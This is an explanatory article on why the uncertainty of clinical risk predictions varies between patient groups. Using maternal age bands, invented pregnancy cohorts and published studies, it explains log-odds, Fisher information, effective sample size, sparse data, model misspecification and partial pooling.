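# How the Uncertainty of Clinical Risk Predictions Differs Between Patient Groups, with Maternal Age as the Main Example

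## What a predicted risk means and how it can be uncertain

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's characteristics to estimate the probability that the patient has or will have some outcome. Doctors use these models to counsel patients and choose treatments. General practitioners in the UK, for example, use QRISK3 to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which helps them decide whether to prescribe statins. CRASH estimates the risk of death or severe disability within six months for hospital patients with a traumatic brain injury. Researchers publish thousands of such models every year, according to *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025). Most of the models return a single risk estimate, with no indication of how far off it might be.

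A predicted risk can be much less certain for some patients than for others. Pregnancy is a good example because most births are to women in their twenties and thirties, while many risks are highest among the youngest and oldest mothers.

Many prediction models are logistic regressions. The developer takes the records of past patients with known outcomes and fits a weight to each characteristic, or predictor. For a new patient, the model adds up the weights that apply and converts the total into a probability. The total is on the log-odds (or logit) scale, where a probability p becomes the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). On that scale 50% is 0, 10% is about −2.2 and 5% is about −2.9. A characteristic with a weight of 0.75 would therefore raise a 5% risk to about 10%, and a 50% risk to about 68%. Machine-learning methods such as decision trees and neural networks combine predictors more flexibly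 than a sum does, and can also produce a probability for each patient.

### A risk describes a group

Suppose a model gives a pregnant woman a 10% risk of preterm birth (birth before 37 completed weeks). This means that among women with the same recorded characteristics, about 10 in 100 deliver preterm. Unlike a blood pressure reading, the 10% is not a measurement of the woman herself, because she will either deliver preterm or she won't.

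A pregnant woman belongs to many groups, and the frequency of an outcome such as preterm birth depends on which group is used. This is called the reference class problem. *Births*, the final US birth statistics for 2024 (Osterman, Hamilton and colleagues), reports that 10.41% of all babies were born preterm. The share was 8.76% among single babies, 61.45% among twins, 14.86% among babies of Black mothers and 9.16% among babies of Asian mothers. A Black woman expecting one baby belongs to several of these groups, and the data do not determine which percentage is her risk. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that truly individual risks do not exist. A predicted risk depends on the choice of predictors, because they define the group from which it is calculated.

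Defining the group by more characteristics makes the women in it more like her, but it also makes the group smaller, and a frequency calculated from a handful of women is unreliable. With enough characteristics, she is the only woman left in the group, and there is no frequency to calculate.

### The size of a risk and the certainty of that size

In a hypothetical example, a model gives two pregnant women the same 10% risk of preterm birth. The 95% uncertainty interval, the range of plausible values for a woman's risk, runs from 9% to 11% for the first woman and from 3% to 30% for the second. The evidence supports a much more precise estimate for the first woman.

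One way to picture the gap is to ask how many similar patients would leave the same doubt about an average. Two preterm births among 20 women give an interval of roughly 3% to 30%. It takes about 350 among 3,500 to give 9% to 11%. Statisticians call this number of patients the effective sample size of an estimate, so the first woman's is about 3,500 and the second's about 20, even if one dataset of many thousands of pregnancies produced both figures. (The second interval looks lopsided around 10%, but on the log-odds scale its two ends are almost equally far from the middle.)

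The size of a predicted risk is separate from its uncertainty, and a low risk can be just as uncertain as a high one. Riley and colleagues describe a hypothetical 54-year-old with a brain injury, for whom the CRASH tool predicts a 59% risk of a bad outcome, with an interval of 47.7% to 69.3%. Every value in that interval is high, so the doctor learns something fairly definite. The doctor would learn almost nothing from an interval of 8.1% to 89.1%.

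The difference matters when someone has to act on the prediction. Clinics often set a risk threshold, a predicted risk at or above which they take some action. If a clinic offered extra monitoring at a predicted risk of 15% or more, neither of the two women would get it. That decision looks safe for the first woman, because her whole interval lies below 15%. But a good part of the second woman's interval lies above 15%, so more information about her might well reverse the decision.

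An interval is trustworthy only if it has the right coverage, meaning that intervals at the 95% level, for example, should contain the true value about 95 times in 100. Many published intervals probably contain it less often than they should, for reasons that come from the different sources of uncertainty.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Even if 10% were exactly right for the first woman's group, nobody could say whether she would be among the 10 in 100. This uncertainty about what will happen to a patient when the risk itself is known is called aleatoric uncertainty. It does not mean the model is wrong, and a bigger dataset does not remove it.

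Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the risk itself, and better data or a better model would reduce it. The interval of 3% to 30% expresses this kind of uncertainty. The boundary between epistemic uncertainty and chance depends on the predictors used. A new blood test that separated the 10% group into women at 2% and women at 40% would let doctors predict some of what had looked like chance.

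Barreñada and colleagues split epistemic uncertainty into three parts:

- Estimation uncertainty comes from fitting a model to a limited sample. Another sample of the same size from the same hospital would have given somewhat different weights, and so a different risk for the same woman. Ordinary confidence intervals measure this part.
- Model uncertainty comes from choosing one form of model over others. One developer might let risk rise in a straight line with maternal age, another might fit a curve, and a third might use a decision tree.
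- Applicability uncertainty comes from using a model on patients unlike those it was built on. The difference can lie in the data, for instance when two hospitals define or measure a predictor differently, or in the population, when patients or clinical practice vary between countries or change over time.

Papers use these terms differently. Riley and colleagues, for example, use "model uncertainty" to mean uncertainty about the parameters of a fitted model, which falls under estimation uncertainty in this scheme. Model builders add to all three parts of the uncertainty because they differ in skill, habits and knowledge of the data.

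### How large each part can be

Most intervals given with a prediction cover only estimation uncertainty. To see how much uncertainty these intervals leave out, Barreñada and colleagues used a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It has six predictors, including the patient's age, tumour diameter and the level of the blood marker CA125. The researchers set aside 100 real patients from a hospital in Leuven, Belgium, then trained a very large number of models on synthetic records that imitated real ones.

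They used 33 approaches to building the model, including several kinds of logistic regression and two tree-based methods, and 6 approaches to defining tumour measurements and filling in missing values. For each combination, they drew the training patients from one of 3 hospitals, in Leuven, Rome or Malmö. They trained each of the 594 resulting combinations on 100 random samples, which gave 59,400 models and therefore 59,400 risk estimates for each of the 100 patients.

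With a single recipe and training samples of 400 patients, the middle 95% of the estimates for a patient spanned 22 percentage points on average. With samples of 10,000, the average span fell to 4 points. Across all the recipes, however, the average span was still 39 points with samples of 10,000.

They also looked at decisions, using a risk threshold of 10%. As the samples grew, the share of models that disagreed with the majority about a patient fell from 6% to 1% with a single recipe, but only from 12% to 11% across all recipes.

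The usual measures of quality gave no warning of this. One of them is discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above patients who do not. The AUC, or c-statistic, expresses it as the chance that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher risk than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The ovarian models averaged 0.92 to 0.93. The other main measure is calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies: of the patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10% should turn out to have the outcome. Average calibration was also much the same whether or not the recipes varied. Both measures summarise many patients at once, so two models can score equally well and still give one patient very different risks. (They can also look good overall and be poor within a subgroup, such as one band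 of maternal age, which is why subgroups need checks of their own.)

The exact figures probably don't carry over to pregnancy. In the ovarian data 37% of tumours were malignant, whereas most serious pregnancy complications are rare, and estimates have less room to spread when an outcome is rare. The average of 39 points also gives every recipe equal weight, so a reader with good reasons to prefer some recipes would get a smaller figure. However, the researchers never varied the six predictors, and they think they have understated the full uncertainty. The order of the sources of uncertainty seems more robust than their sizes, because a large dataset reduces estimation uncertainty but leaves most of the rest.

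Barreñada and colleagues found that the models still improved decisions across the whole group of patients, and they argue that this is enough to justify using such a model.

When comparing patient groups, the averages matter less than the variation around them. At the largest sample size, the same set of models gave risk estimates that spanned 5 percentage points for one patient and 99 for another.

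### Births and outcomes by maternal age

Maternal age is convenient for studying such differences because nearly every birth record includes it and official statistics report on it every year. Five bands are useful here: under 20, 20–34, 35–39, 40–44, and 45 and over. *Births* (Hamilton, Osterman and Gregory, 2026), the provisional US count for 2025, gives the number of births at each age. *Infant Mortality in the United States, 2024* (Ely and Driscoll, 2026) gives the rate at which babies die before their first birthday. For preterm birth among older mothers, *How babies are affected by their mother's age* (Uppsala University, 2025) summarises a Swedish study of 312,221 babies, all from single pregnancies in 2010–2022 with mothers aged 35 or over.

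| Maternal age | US births, 2025 | Share of US births | US infant deaths per 1,000 births, 2024 | Preterm births, Sweden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 20 | 127,283 | 3.5% | 9.78 (ages 15–19) | outside the study |
| 20–34 | 2,684,637 | 74.4% | 4.65 to 6.89 | outside the study |
| 35–39 | 640,234 | 17.8% | 4.90 | 4.8% |
| 40–44 | 142,927 | 4.0% | 6.96 (40 and over) | 6.1% |
| 45 and over | 11,319 | 0.3% | 6.96 (40 and over) | 8.4% |

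About 92% of the births are to women aged 20 to 39, and about one in 320 is to a woman of 45 or over. Osterman and colleagues count 1,188 births to women of 50 and over in 2024, up from 144 in 1997. The US fertility rate among women of 40 and over rose by 24% between 2015 and 2024, according to *A Decade of Changes in State Fertility Rates* (2026), a brief from the CDC, the US public health agency. A model built on records from ten years ago is therefore based on a smaller proportion of these women than clinics now treat.

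Infant mortality is highest for the babies of girls under 15, at 18.53 per 1,000, falls to its lowest for mothers of 30 to 34, and then rises again. *Fetal Mortality*, the US statistics on deaths before birth in 2023, also shows the highest rates for mothers under 15 and mothers of 40 and over. In Sweden, the risk of stillbirth roughly doubled with age but stayed below 1%, rising from 0.42% of births to women of 35 to 39 to 0.83% of births to women of 45 and over.

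Some of this pattern may reflect other factors associated with age. Uppsala University notes that older mothers have a higher BMI on average and more often conceive with assisted reproduction. *Maternal age and the risk of low birthweight and pre-term delivery*, a study of about 2.6 million births in four Nordic countries, partly addresses this by comparing siblings, who share many of their mother's traits. The risks still rose with age. Compared with ages 26–27, the risk of low birthweight at 38–39 was higher by 2.2 percentage points in Denmark, 2.1 in Norway, 2.4 in Sweden and only 0.9 in Finland. A prediction model can use age whether or not age causes the outcome. But if the link between age and outcome differs even between neighbouring countries with similar health systems, a model from one may not fit another.

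The gap can be much larger. *Delayed motherhood* (Karabulut, Kantarci and colleagues, 2026) reports that 21.0% of women aged 45 and over delivered preterm at a referral hospital in Turkey, against 8.4% in the Swedish study. The Turkish group had only 143 women, so there is some estimation uncertainty, but a 95% interval around its figure runs from about 15% to 28%, well above the Swedish figure. Most of the difference must come from the setting and from who was counted. Referral hospitals attract complicated pregnancies, whereas the Swedish study used a register covering the whole country and left out twins. This is applicability uncertainty, which an interval from either dataset alone would not show.

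Even a whole country has little data on the rarest outcomes. *Maternal Mortality Rates in the United States, 2024* (Hoyert, 2026) reports 62.3 maternal deaths per 100,000 births among women of 40 and over, against 13.7 among women under 25. The higher rate is based on 95 deaths. The rate for women of 40 and over was 138.5 in 2021 and 59.8 in 2023. Some of that change was real, since rates for younger women also peaked in 2021, but the small number of deaths makes it hard to tell how much. For Asian women of 40 and over, who had 16,322 births in 2024, the statisticians publish no rate because it would not meet their standard of reliability. A prediction model normally has no such rule and returns a percentage for anyone whose details a clinician enters, unless its developers have built in abstention, where the model withholds its prediction and leaves the case to the clinician.

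A hospital dataset of 10,000 births with the American distribution of maternal ages would contain about 2,700 births to women aged 25 to 29 and about 31 to women aged 45 and over. At the Swedish rate, two or three of those 31 births would be preterm. A model fitted to these records would produce risks for a woman of 28 and a woman of 46 to the same number of decimal places. How much less certain is the risk for the woman of 46, and why?

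## How few patients and rare combinations widen the interval

In an invented cohort of 10,000 pregnancies, 7,600 women are aged 20–34 and 30 are aged 45 and over. The risk of a particular complication is 6% in the younger group and 15% in the older one. A logistic regression with a separate term for each age band would give the younger women a 95% uncertainty interval of about 5.5% to 6.6%. The older women's interval would be about 25 times as wide, from 6.1% to 32.5%.

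Both intervals cover only estimation uncertainty. For a logistic regression, a short formula gives the size of this uncertainty for any patient, so researchers can work out who will get a wide interval before they collect any data.

### The formula for a single group

The simplest model has no predictors and gives all n patients the same risk, p. Each patient's outcome counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so its variance (its average squared distance from the mean) is p(1−p). The estimated risk is the average of these outcomes. If the patients are independent, the variance of that estimate is p(1−p)/n.

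Logistic regression works on the log-odds scale, however. Near a risk of p, a small change in the risk changes the log-odds by 1/[p(1−p)] times as much. At a risk of 10%, for example, one percentage point moves the log-odds by about 0.11. A variance changes by the square of that factor, so:

variance of the log-odds = [p(1−p)/n] × 1/[p(1−p)]² = 1/[n p(1−p)]

The square root of this variance is the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimated log-odds, because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. Converting the two ends back into probabilities gives the interval for the risk.

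The quantity n p(1−p) is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine the log-odds. Each patient adds p(1−p), which is 0.25 at a risk of 50%, 0.09 at 10% and about 0.01 at 1%. Determining the log-odds of a rare outcome with the same precision therefore takes many more patients. This dependence on the risk is a feature of yes-or-no outcomes. For a measurement such as birth weight, which developers usually predict with linear regression, the precision of a prediction does not depend on the predicted value, as Whittle, Riley and colleagues (2026) point out in part 3 of *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*.

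### The formula with predictors

A model with predictors has several weights to estimate, and a patient's log-odds inherits the uncertainty of all the weights that apply. In part 1 of the same series, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) write the variance for a new patient as:

variance of the patient's log-odds = x I⁻¹ x′ / n

Here x is the patient's characteristics written as a row of numbers, usually starting with a 1 for the model's baseline, and x′ is the same row written as a column. I is the unit information matrix, which is the average information per patient. Researchers calculate it by multiplying p(1−p) by x′x for each patient and taking the mean. x′x is a grid with one cell for each pair of terms in the model. If the characteristics are coded as 1 or 0, a patient adds to a cell only if she has both of the cell's characteristics, so the cells for a rare characteristic contain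 small numbers.

Inverting the matrix turns little information about a weight into a large variance. Dividing by n then gives the variances of the estimated weights and their covariances, which describe how an error in one weight tends to go with an error in another. Multiplying by x on both sides combines the errors of the weights that apply to this patient.

The size of the dataset affects the variance only through the division by n. The variance is therefore inversely proportional to n and the standard error to the square root of n, so halving the width of the interval on the log-odds scale takes four times the data. In the invented cohort, the interval would narrow from 6.1–32.5% to 9.7–22.6% if there were 120 women of 45 and over instead of 30. The cohort would need 40,000 pregnancies to include that many at the same age distribution.

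The formula assumes that the model has the right form and that the patients are independent. Independence does not quite hold if some women appear in the records with several pregnancies. Under these assumptions, a 95% interval should contain the true value in about 95% of repetitions of the whole study with the same sample size, predictors and type of regression (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025, part 2 of the series). In the banded model, the true value is the risk among all women in the same age band.

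### The invented cohort band by band

With one term per age band and no separate baseline, x has a 1 for the woman's own band and a 0 for each of the other four. No woman belongs to two bands, so the unit information matrix has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, where each band's entry is its share of the cohort times p(1−p). For a woman in a given band, the general formula then reduces to the one for a single group, with n as the number of women in her band. (Software usually codes one band as the baseline and the others as differences from it, but the risks and intervals come out the same.)

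The table applies this to the whole cohort. Its counts and risks are illustrative, but the share of women aged 45 and over (0.3%) matches the US figure.

| Maternal age | Women | Risk | Expected complications | Standard error of the log-odds | 95% interval for the risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 20 | 400 | 8% | 32 | 0.18 | 5.7–11.1% |
| 20–34 | 7,600 | 6% | 456 | 0.05 | 5.5–6.6% |
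| 35–39 | 1,600 | 7% | 112 | 0.10 | 5.8–8.4% |
| 40–44 | 370 | 10% | 37 | 0.17 | 7.3–13.5% |
| 45 and over | 30 | 15% | 4.5 | 0.51 | 6.1–32.5% |

For the oldest band, n p(1−p) is 30 × 0.15 × 0.85, or about 3.8, so the standard error of the log-odds is 0.51. A risk of 15% is −1.73 on the log-odds scale. Subtracting and adding 1.96 standard errors gives −2.74 and −0.73, which convert back to risks of 6.1% and 32.5%.

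The table's intervals are based on the number of complications expected if the assumed risks are true, which can be a fraction such as 4.5. A real sample would have a whole number of complications and give a somewhat different estimate and interval, especially in a small age band. If 30 women each have a 15% risk, the number of complications will be between 1 and 8 in about 96% of samples, so the estimated risk could easily be anywhere from 3% to 27%. One more complication among these 30 women raises the estimate by 3.3 percentage points, compared with about 0.01 points among the 7,600 women aged 20–34.

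The oldest women differ from those aged 20–34 in both risk and number, but the number affects the width of the interval far more. A group of 7,600 women with a 15% risk would have an interval of 14.2% to 15.8%, while a group of 30 women with a 6% risk would have one of 1.4% to 22.4%. On the log-odds scale, the higher risk reduces the standard error, because each woman at 15% contributes more than twice as much information as a woman at 6%. For the same reason, the standard error is slightly smaller at 40–44 than under 20, even though the 40–44 band has fewer women.

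Estimates for a minority of patients can be almost as precise as those for the majority if the sample includes enough of them. Part 2 of the series includes a model for the recurrence of breast cancer within five years, in which 26% of the patients were premenopausal. For a planned sample of 920 patients, which would include more than 200 premenopausal women, Riley and colleagues calculated a mean interval width of 14 percentage points for premenopausal women and 13 points for the rest. In the invented cohort, estimates for women of 45 and over are much more uncertain because there are only 30 women in that group.

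Researchers can also turn the formula around to find the sample size that would give a chosen precision:

n = x I⁻¹ x′ / target variance

To estimate the log-odds for women of 45 and over as precisely as the cohort does for women of 40 to 44, the variance would have to be about 0.030. For the oldest band, x I⁻¹ x′ is 1/(0.003 × 0.1275), or about 2,600. Dividing this by the target variance gives a cohort of about 87,000 pregnancies, which would include 261 women of 45 and over and give them an interval of 11.2% to 19.9%. This is still wider in percentage points than the interval for women of 40 to 44, because the same error in the log-odds changes the risk more at 15% than at 10%. Matching the width in percentage points would take roughly 170,000 pregnancies.

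Almost all of the extra records would belong to younger women, whose risks the model already estimates well. If researchers could recruit women aged 45 and over directly, they would need only about 230 more of them to reach the first target.

### Effective sample size

Standard errors on the log-odds scale mean little to most clinicians or patients, but they can be converted into effective sample sizes. To derive the conversion, Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, imagine a group of n_eff patients with exactly the same predictor values as the patient in question, whose observed average outcome happens to equal the predicted risk, p. The variance of that average would be p(1−p)/n_eff. The effective sample size is the value of n_eff that makes this equal to the variance of the model's own risk estimate:

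p(1−p)/n_eff = variance of the estimated risk

The variance of the estimated risk is approximately the variance of the log-odds times [p(1−p)]², so:

n_eff = 1/[variance of the log-odds × p(1−p)]

In the banded model, the variance of the log-odds is 1/[n p(1−p)], where n is the number of women in the band, so n_eff equals n. The estimate for a woman of 46 is therefore based on 30 women's outcomes and the estimate for a woman of 28 on 7,600, even though both come from a model fitted to 10,000 pregnancies.

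The same arithmetic works on a published interval, because its width on the log-odds scale divided by 3.92 gives the standard error. For the hypothetical 54-year-old with a brain injury and a predicted risk of 59%, the interval of 47.7% to 69.3% corresponds to an effective sample size of about 77 patients. An interval of 8.1% to 89.1% would correspond to about three patients.

In most models, groups share some of the weights, so the effective sample size differs from the number of patients in any one group. Thomassen and colleagues illustrate this with 1,214 heart attack patients, of whom only 28 were in shock when they arrived at the hospital. They fitted a logistic regression to predict death within 30 days from age and shock. For the patients in shock, the effective sample size ranged from 22 to 56. Telling one of these patients that the prediction comes from a study of 1,214 patients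 would be very misleading about how much evidence supports it.

If the model used age alone, those 28 patients would have much larger effective sample sizes. But shock strongly predicts death, so a model without it would underestimate their risk. Including a rare but important characteristic brings the estimates closer to the truth for the patients who have it, at the price of much more uncertainty. (In an example about kidney injury, Riley and colleagues find a similar price for adding ethnicity to a model.)

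Adding terms to a model also lowers the average effective sample size. In linear regression, the harmonic mean of the effective sample sizes equals the number of patients divided by the number of weights. The harmonic mean is a type of average that small values pull down strongly. The same rule applies to the banded model, so with 10,000 women the harmonic mean is 2,000 for five bands and would be 1,000 for ten.

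Even with a large dataset, predictions for some patients can be very uncertain. Thomassen and colleagues also fitted two published models to data from 23,034 American heart attack patients. Five patients had an effective sample size below 30 in the model with 7 predictors and 13 weights, and sixteen did in the model with 15 predictors and 29 weights.

In logistic regression, the effective sample size can grow very large as a predicted risk approaches 0% or 100%, even for an unusual patient. Some of the younger patients among the 1,214 had effective sample sizes above 1,214. The measure is therefore best read as another way of expressing the standard error, calculated on the assumption that the model's form is correct. *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions* (Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues, 2025) extends the measure to machine-learning models.

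### Rare combinations

A patient's combination of characteristics can be rare even if none of them is especially rare alone. If the invented cohort matched the 2024 American birth statistics from Osterman, Hamilton and colleagues, about five of its 30 women aged 45 and over would be Black, and only one or two of those five would be having their first child. The whole country recorded 28 births to American Indian and Alaska Native women aged 45 to 49 that year, about one in 130,000 births.

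Most logistic regressions have only one weight per characteristic, so the weight for a first child is estimated from first-time mothers of all ages. The estimate for a woman with a rare combination of characteristics therefore draws on the records of women who share only some of them. A model with a separate term for every combination would have almost no data for her. Even with one weight per characteristic, her estimate uses several weights, and the errors in the less certain ones carry over to it.

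Riley and colleagues use the example of an existing model with only three predictors, which estimates the risk that a person with diabetes will develop a foot ulcer within two years. The predictors are insensitivity to a monofilament (a nylon thread that tests feeling in the foot), at least one missing foot pulse, and a previous ulcer or amputation. The log-odds are −3.81 for a patient with none of these, and rise by 1.11 for insensitivity, 0.70 for a missing pulse and 1.95 for a previous ulcer or amputation. The researchers supposed that a team wanted to update the model with new data. They took the frequencies of all eight predictor combinations from the original data, simulated 10,000 patients to calculate the unit information matrix, and then worked out the intervals to expect from different sample sizes.

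An earlier method for choosing a sample size recommended at least 453 patients, about 27 of whom would develop an ulcer. That is enough to estimate the overall risk precisely and to limit overfitting, where a model fits chance patterns in its own sample. With 453 patients, the intervals would average 8 percentage points wide but range from 3 to 42. They would average 14 points among patients with a missing foot pulse and 6 among the others.

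The table shows three of the eight combinations. Riley and colleagues report the interval for patients with all three characteristics, and the other intervals and the effective sample sizes follow from the same formula.

| Characteristics | Share of patients | Expected number among 453 | Risk | 95% interval | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None of the three | 56.3% | 255 | 0.02 | 0.01–0.04 | about 360 |
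| All three | 2.1% | 10 | 0.49 | 0.28–0.70 | about 20 |
| Missing pulse and previous ulcer or amputation only | 1.2% | 5 | 0.24 | 0.10–0.48 | about 18 |

The combination in the last row is the rarest according to the paper's frequencies, although the paper describes the patients with a risk of 0.49 as having the rarest one. As expected, the patients in the last row have a wider interval on the log-odds scale than those with a risk of 0.49. Their interval is slightly narrower in percentage points because a given error in the log-odds changes the risk most when the risk is near 50%.

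Only about five of the 453 patients would have the rarest combination, but the shared weights would make their estimate as precise as one from 18 similar patients, which is the effective sample size. This gain depends on the assumption that the weights can be added together. If a missing pulse mattered more for people who had already had an ulcer, the model would need another term for that combination, and the interval would widen.

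Riley and colleagues calculate that the study would need 9,126 patients for every interval to have a width of 0.1 or less. That is about twenty times the minimum, and it would make the widest interval about a quarter as wide. The patients with a risk of 0.49 determine this number, and whether they need such a precise estimate depends on the risk threshold for treatment.

Many prediction models are developed with fewer patients than the recommended minimum. In *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023) reviewed 119 studies published in July 2020. Only nine justified their sample size. They could calculate the recommended minimum for 94 studies, and 73% of those had used too few patients to meet it. The minimum is set for the model as a whole, so patients with unusual combinations of characteristics probably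 had very uncertain estimates in most of these studies.

### When a band has almost no cases

The formula is an approximation that works well when every group has a reasonable number of patients with and without the outcome. It still does fairly well with 30 women and a risk of 15%. For comparison, the Wilson interval, which *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) recommends for small samples, would be 6.3% to 31.6%. The textbook method of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors on the probability scale would give 2.2% to 27.8%. The paper shows that this method's coverage is erratic and that the usual rules for when it is safe to use are unreliable.

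Rarer outcomes cause a more serious problem, because a small group may have no cases. At the Swedish stillbirth rate of 0.83% for women of 45 and over, a group of 30 such women has a 78% chance of having no stillbirths. If they had none, the best-fitting risk for their age band would be zero, which is minus infinity on the log-odds scale. Statisticians call this separation. *Bring More Data!*, a study of how larger samples remove separation, notes that the simplest case is a two-by-two table with an empty cell, such as a table of age band against stillbirth in which no older woman has had a stillbirth.

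Software may still print a finite weight for the band. But that number depends on when the program stops searching for a better fit, and the standard error grows towards infinity, according to *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model‐Based Regression Standardization* (2026). The usual formula would then give an interval from practically 0% to practically 100%. The 30 women provide more information than that. The Wilson interval for no cases among 30 is 0% to 11.4%, although its upper end is still nearly 14 times the Swedish rate.

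With only a few cases, the weight a model estimates looks ordinary but tends to be too far from zero, so its interval is in the wrong place as well as wide. *Bias in Odds Ratios From Logistic Regression Methods With Sparse Data Sets* notes that this can also happen in large studies, when few patients have a particular combination of outcome and characteristics. It describes a study of patients with abnormal heart rhythms in which vascular disease appeared to multiply the odds of a clot-related event by 7.83, with a 95% interval from 1.19 to 52.53. Other researchers objected that sparse data might have biased the estimate.

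A developer can avoid nearly empty age bands by fitting age as a straight line, so that the records of younger women help to estimate the risk at 46. This would make the interval much narrower, but the interval would be trustworthy only if the risk followed the line.

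## When a narrow interval is wrong

Suppose a pregnant woman of 46 belongs to the invented cohort of 10,000 pregnancies, in which the true risk of the complication at 45 and over is 15%. A developer who does not know this could fit a logistic regression that ignores age, one in which the log-odds follow a straight line with age, or one with a separate term for each age band. The straight line needs exact ages, so assume that the women in the five bands are 18, 28, 37, 42 and 46 years old. If each band has its expected number of complications, the models give these illustrative results for the woman of 46:

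| How the model uses age | Estimated risk | 95% interval | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | 6.4% | 6.0–6.9% | 10,000 |
| Straight line on the log-odds scale | 8.4% | 6.5–10.8% | about 670 |
| One term per age band | 15% | 6.1–32.5% | 30 |

Only the widest interval contains the true risk. Someone who compared the intervals without knowing that risk would probably prefer the model without age, even though its estimate is the least accurate.

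The formula for these intervals assumes that the model has the right form, so it measures only how much the estimate would vary between samples. If the model leaves out age, every sample of 10,000 would give a risk close to 6.4%, the average for the whole cohort, so the interval is narrow. That figure is wrong for a woman of 46, although it is correct for a pregnant woman whose age is unknown.

The straight line, by contrast, fails because women of 28 and 37 make up 92% of the cohort and largely determine the slope, and the risk rises only gently between those ages. The steeper rise after 40 hardly affects the line because it involves only 400 women. The line gives 7.9% at 42, where the true risk is 10%, and 5.3% at 18, where it is 8%, and neither interval contains the true risk. The intervals at 28 and 37 do, so 92% of women across the cohort have an interval that contains the true risk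 for their age. That looks close to the nominal 95%, but none of the 800 women in the other three bands has such an interval.

### Why more data does not help

With a hundred times as many pregnancies, the straight-line model's interval at age 46 would narrow to 8.2–8.6%, still around the wrong value. As data accumulate, a wrongly specified model's estimate settles on what statisticians call its pseudo-true value. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson, 2026), which uses a straight-line logistic regression as one of its examples, shows that pseudo-true values are a sound basis for decisions only in special cases, such as when the decision-maker believes the model's errors are negligible.

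Machine-learning methods have the same gap, according to *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025). Common methods measure how much a model's predictions vary but leave out bias, the systematic distance between the average prediction and the truth. A prediction can therefore be systematically wrong and still have a low estimate of epistemic uncertainty. A reply, *Can we trust our models?* (2026), accepts that the spread of a calibrated uncertainty estimate cannot include bias, but argues that such estimates can still be trustworthy locally. The straight line's interval, for example, is fine at age 28 but wrong at 46, and readers cannot tell this from its width.

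A developer can test directly for a poor fit. In the invented cohort, a chi-squared test of the line against the frequencies in the five bands would give a p-value of about 0.01, so a careful developer would notice the poor fit. But more than half of the discrepancy comes from the women under 20. The 30 oldest women contribute little, because the difference between their 4.5 complications and the 2.5 predicted by the line could easily be due to chance. If the line had fit poorly only for them, the test would probably have missed it.

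Many developers don't report checking the shape of the relationship between a continuous predictor and the outcome. In *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression*, Ma, Dhiman and colleagues (2023) reviewed 118 studies published in July 2020 and found that 100 reported no such check. Of those 100, 38 assumed a straight-line relationship for every continuous predictor, 40 cut every one into categories, and 22 did some of each.

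Age categories also assume a shape for the risk, with jumps at each boundary and flat stretches in between, which Ma and colleagues consider biologically implausible. The banded model is right in the invented cohort only because everyone in a band was given the same risk. In a real hospital, a woman of 45 and a woman of 50 would probably have different risks, and a single term for both would hide the difference.

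### Borrowing strength

The straight line has an effective sample size of about 670 at age 46, although the cohort contains only 30 women of that age. The rest of the information comes from younger women, which statisticians call borrowing strength. Because the straight-line model is incorrect here, the figure of 670 does not hold.

Borrowing can still be worthwhile, because a separate estimate from 30 women varies so much between samples that a slightly biased but more stable one can be closer to the truth on average. In the invented cohort, the line would have a lower average squared error (on the log-odds scale) than the separate estimate if the true risk at 46 were, say, 10%, but not if it were above about 13%. The developer cannot tell from the 30 women which case applies, since the women's data are compatible with any risk from 6% to 32%.

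Almost every useful model uses data from some groups to help estimate risk in others to some extent, as the foot-ulcer model does through its shared weights. The resulting interval is conditional on an assumption about what the groups share, and that assumption matters most for the groups with the least data.

### Curves and partial pooling

A smooth curve relies on data from other ages less than a straight line does, but more than separate age bands do. Adding a term for age squared lets the line bend once. In the invented cohort, this model estimates a risk of 13.4% at age 46, with an interval of 9.3% to 19.0% and an effective sample size of about 190. The interval contains the true risk and is much narrower than the banded model's.

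This works well partly because the invented risks lie close to such a curve. If the true risk at 46 were 25%, the same type of model would give about 15%, with an upper limit near 21%, because the curve would again depend mainly on younger women.

Ma and colleagues recommend more flexible methods such as restricted cubic splines, which join several curved pieces at points called knots. *Modeling non-linear relationships in epidemiological data* explains that a spline with three knots needs only one more weight than a straight line. But cubic curves behave erratically beyond the outermost knots, so developers usually force them to be straight there, according to *Non-linear relationships in clinical research*. In the invented cohort, 96% of women are under 40, so a spline with its last knot at the 95th percentile of age would be straight from the late thirties onwards, where the risk starts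 to climb.

Partial pooling keeps the separate bands but shrinks each band's estimate towards a shared centre. In a simple version, a band keeps this share of its own estimate on the log-odds scale:

share kept = τ²/(τ² + v)

Here v is the variance of the band's own estimate, and τ is the standard deviation of the true log-odds across bands. The model can estimate τ from the data. With τ at 0.4, roughly its true value in the invented cohort, the band's own estimate gets 99% of the weight for women aged 20–34 and 38% for the oldest women. The estimated risk at 46 becomes about 10%, with an interval of roughly 6% to 18%.

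That interval contains the truth, but the estimate is too low because the oldest women really differ from the rest. According to *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026), full pooling, which shrinks the estimate all the way to the centre, reduces the average squared error only when the squared distance between the group's true value and the centre is smaller than v. For the oldest band, the squared distance is about 0.49 and v is 0.26, so full pooling would increase the error. Partial pooling gives an average squared error of about 0.24, only slightly better than no pooling.

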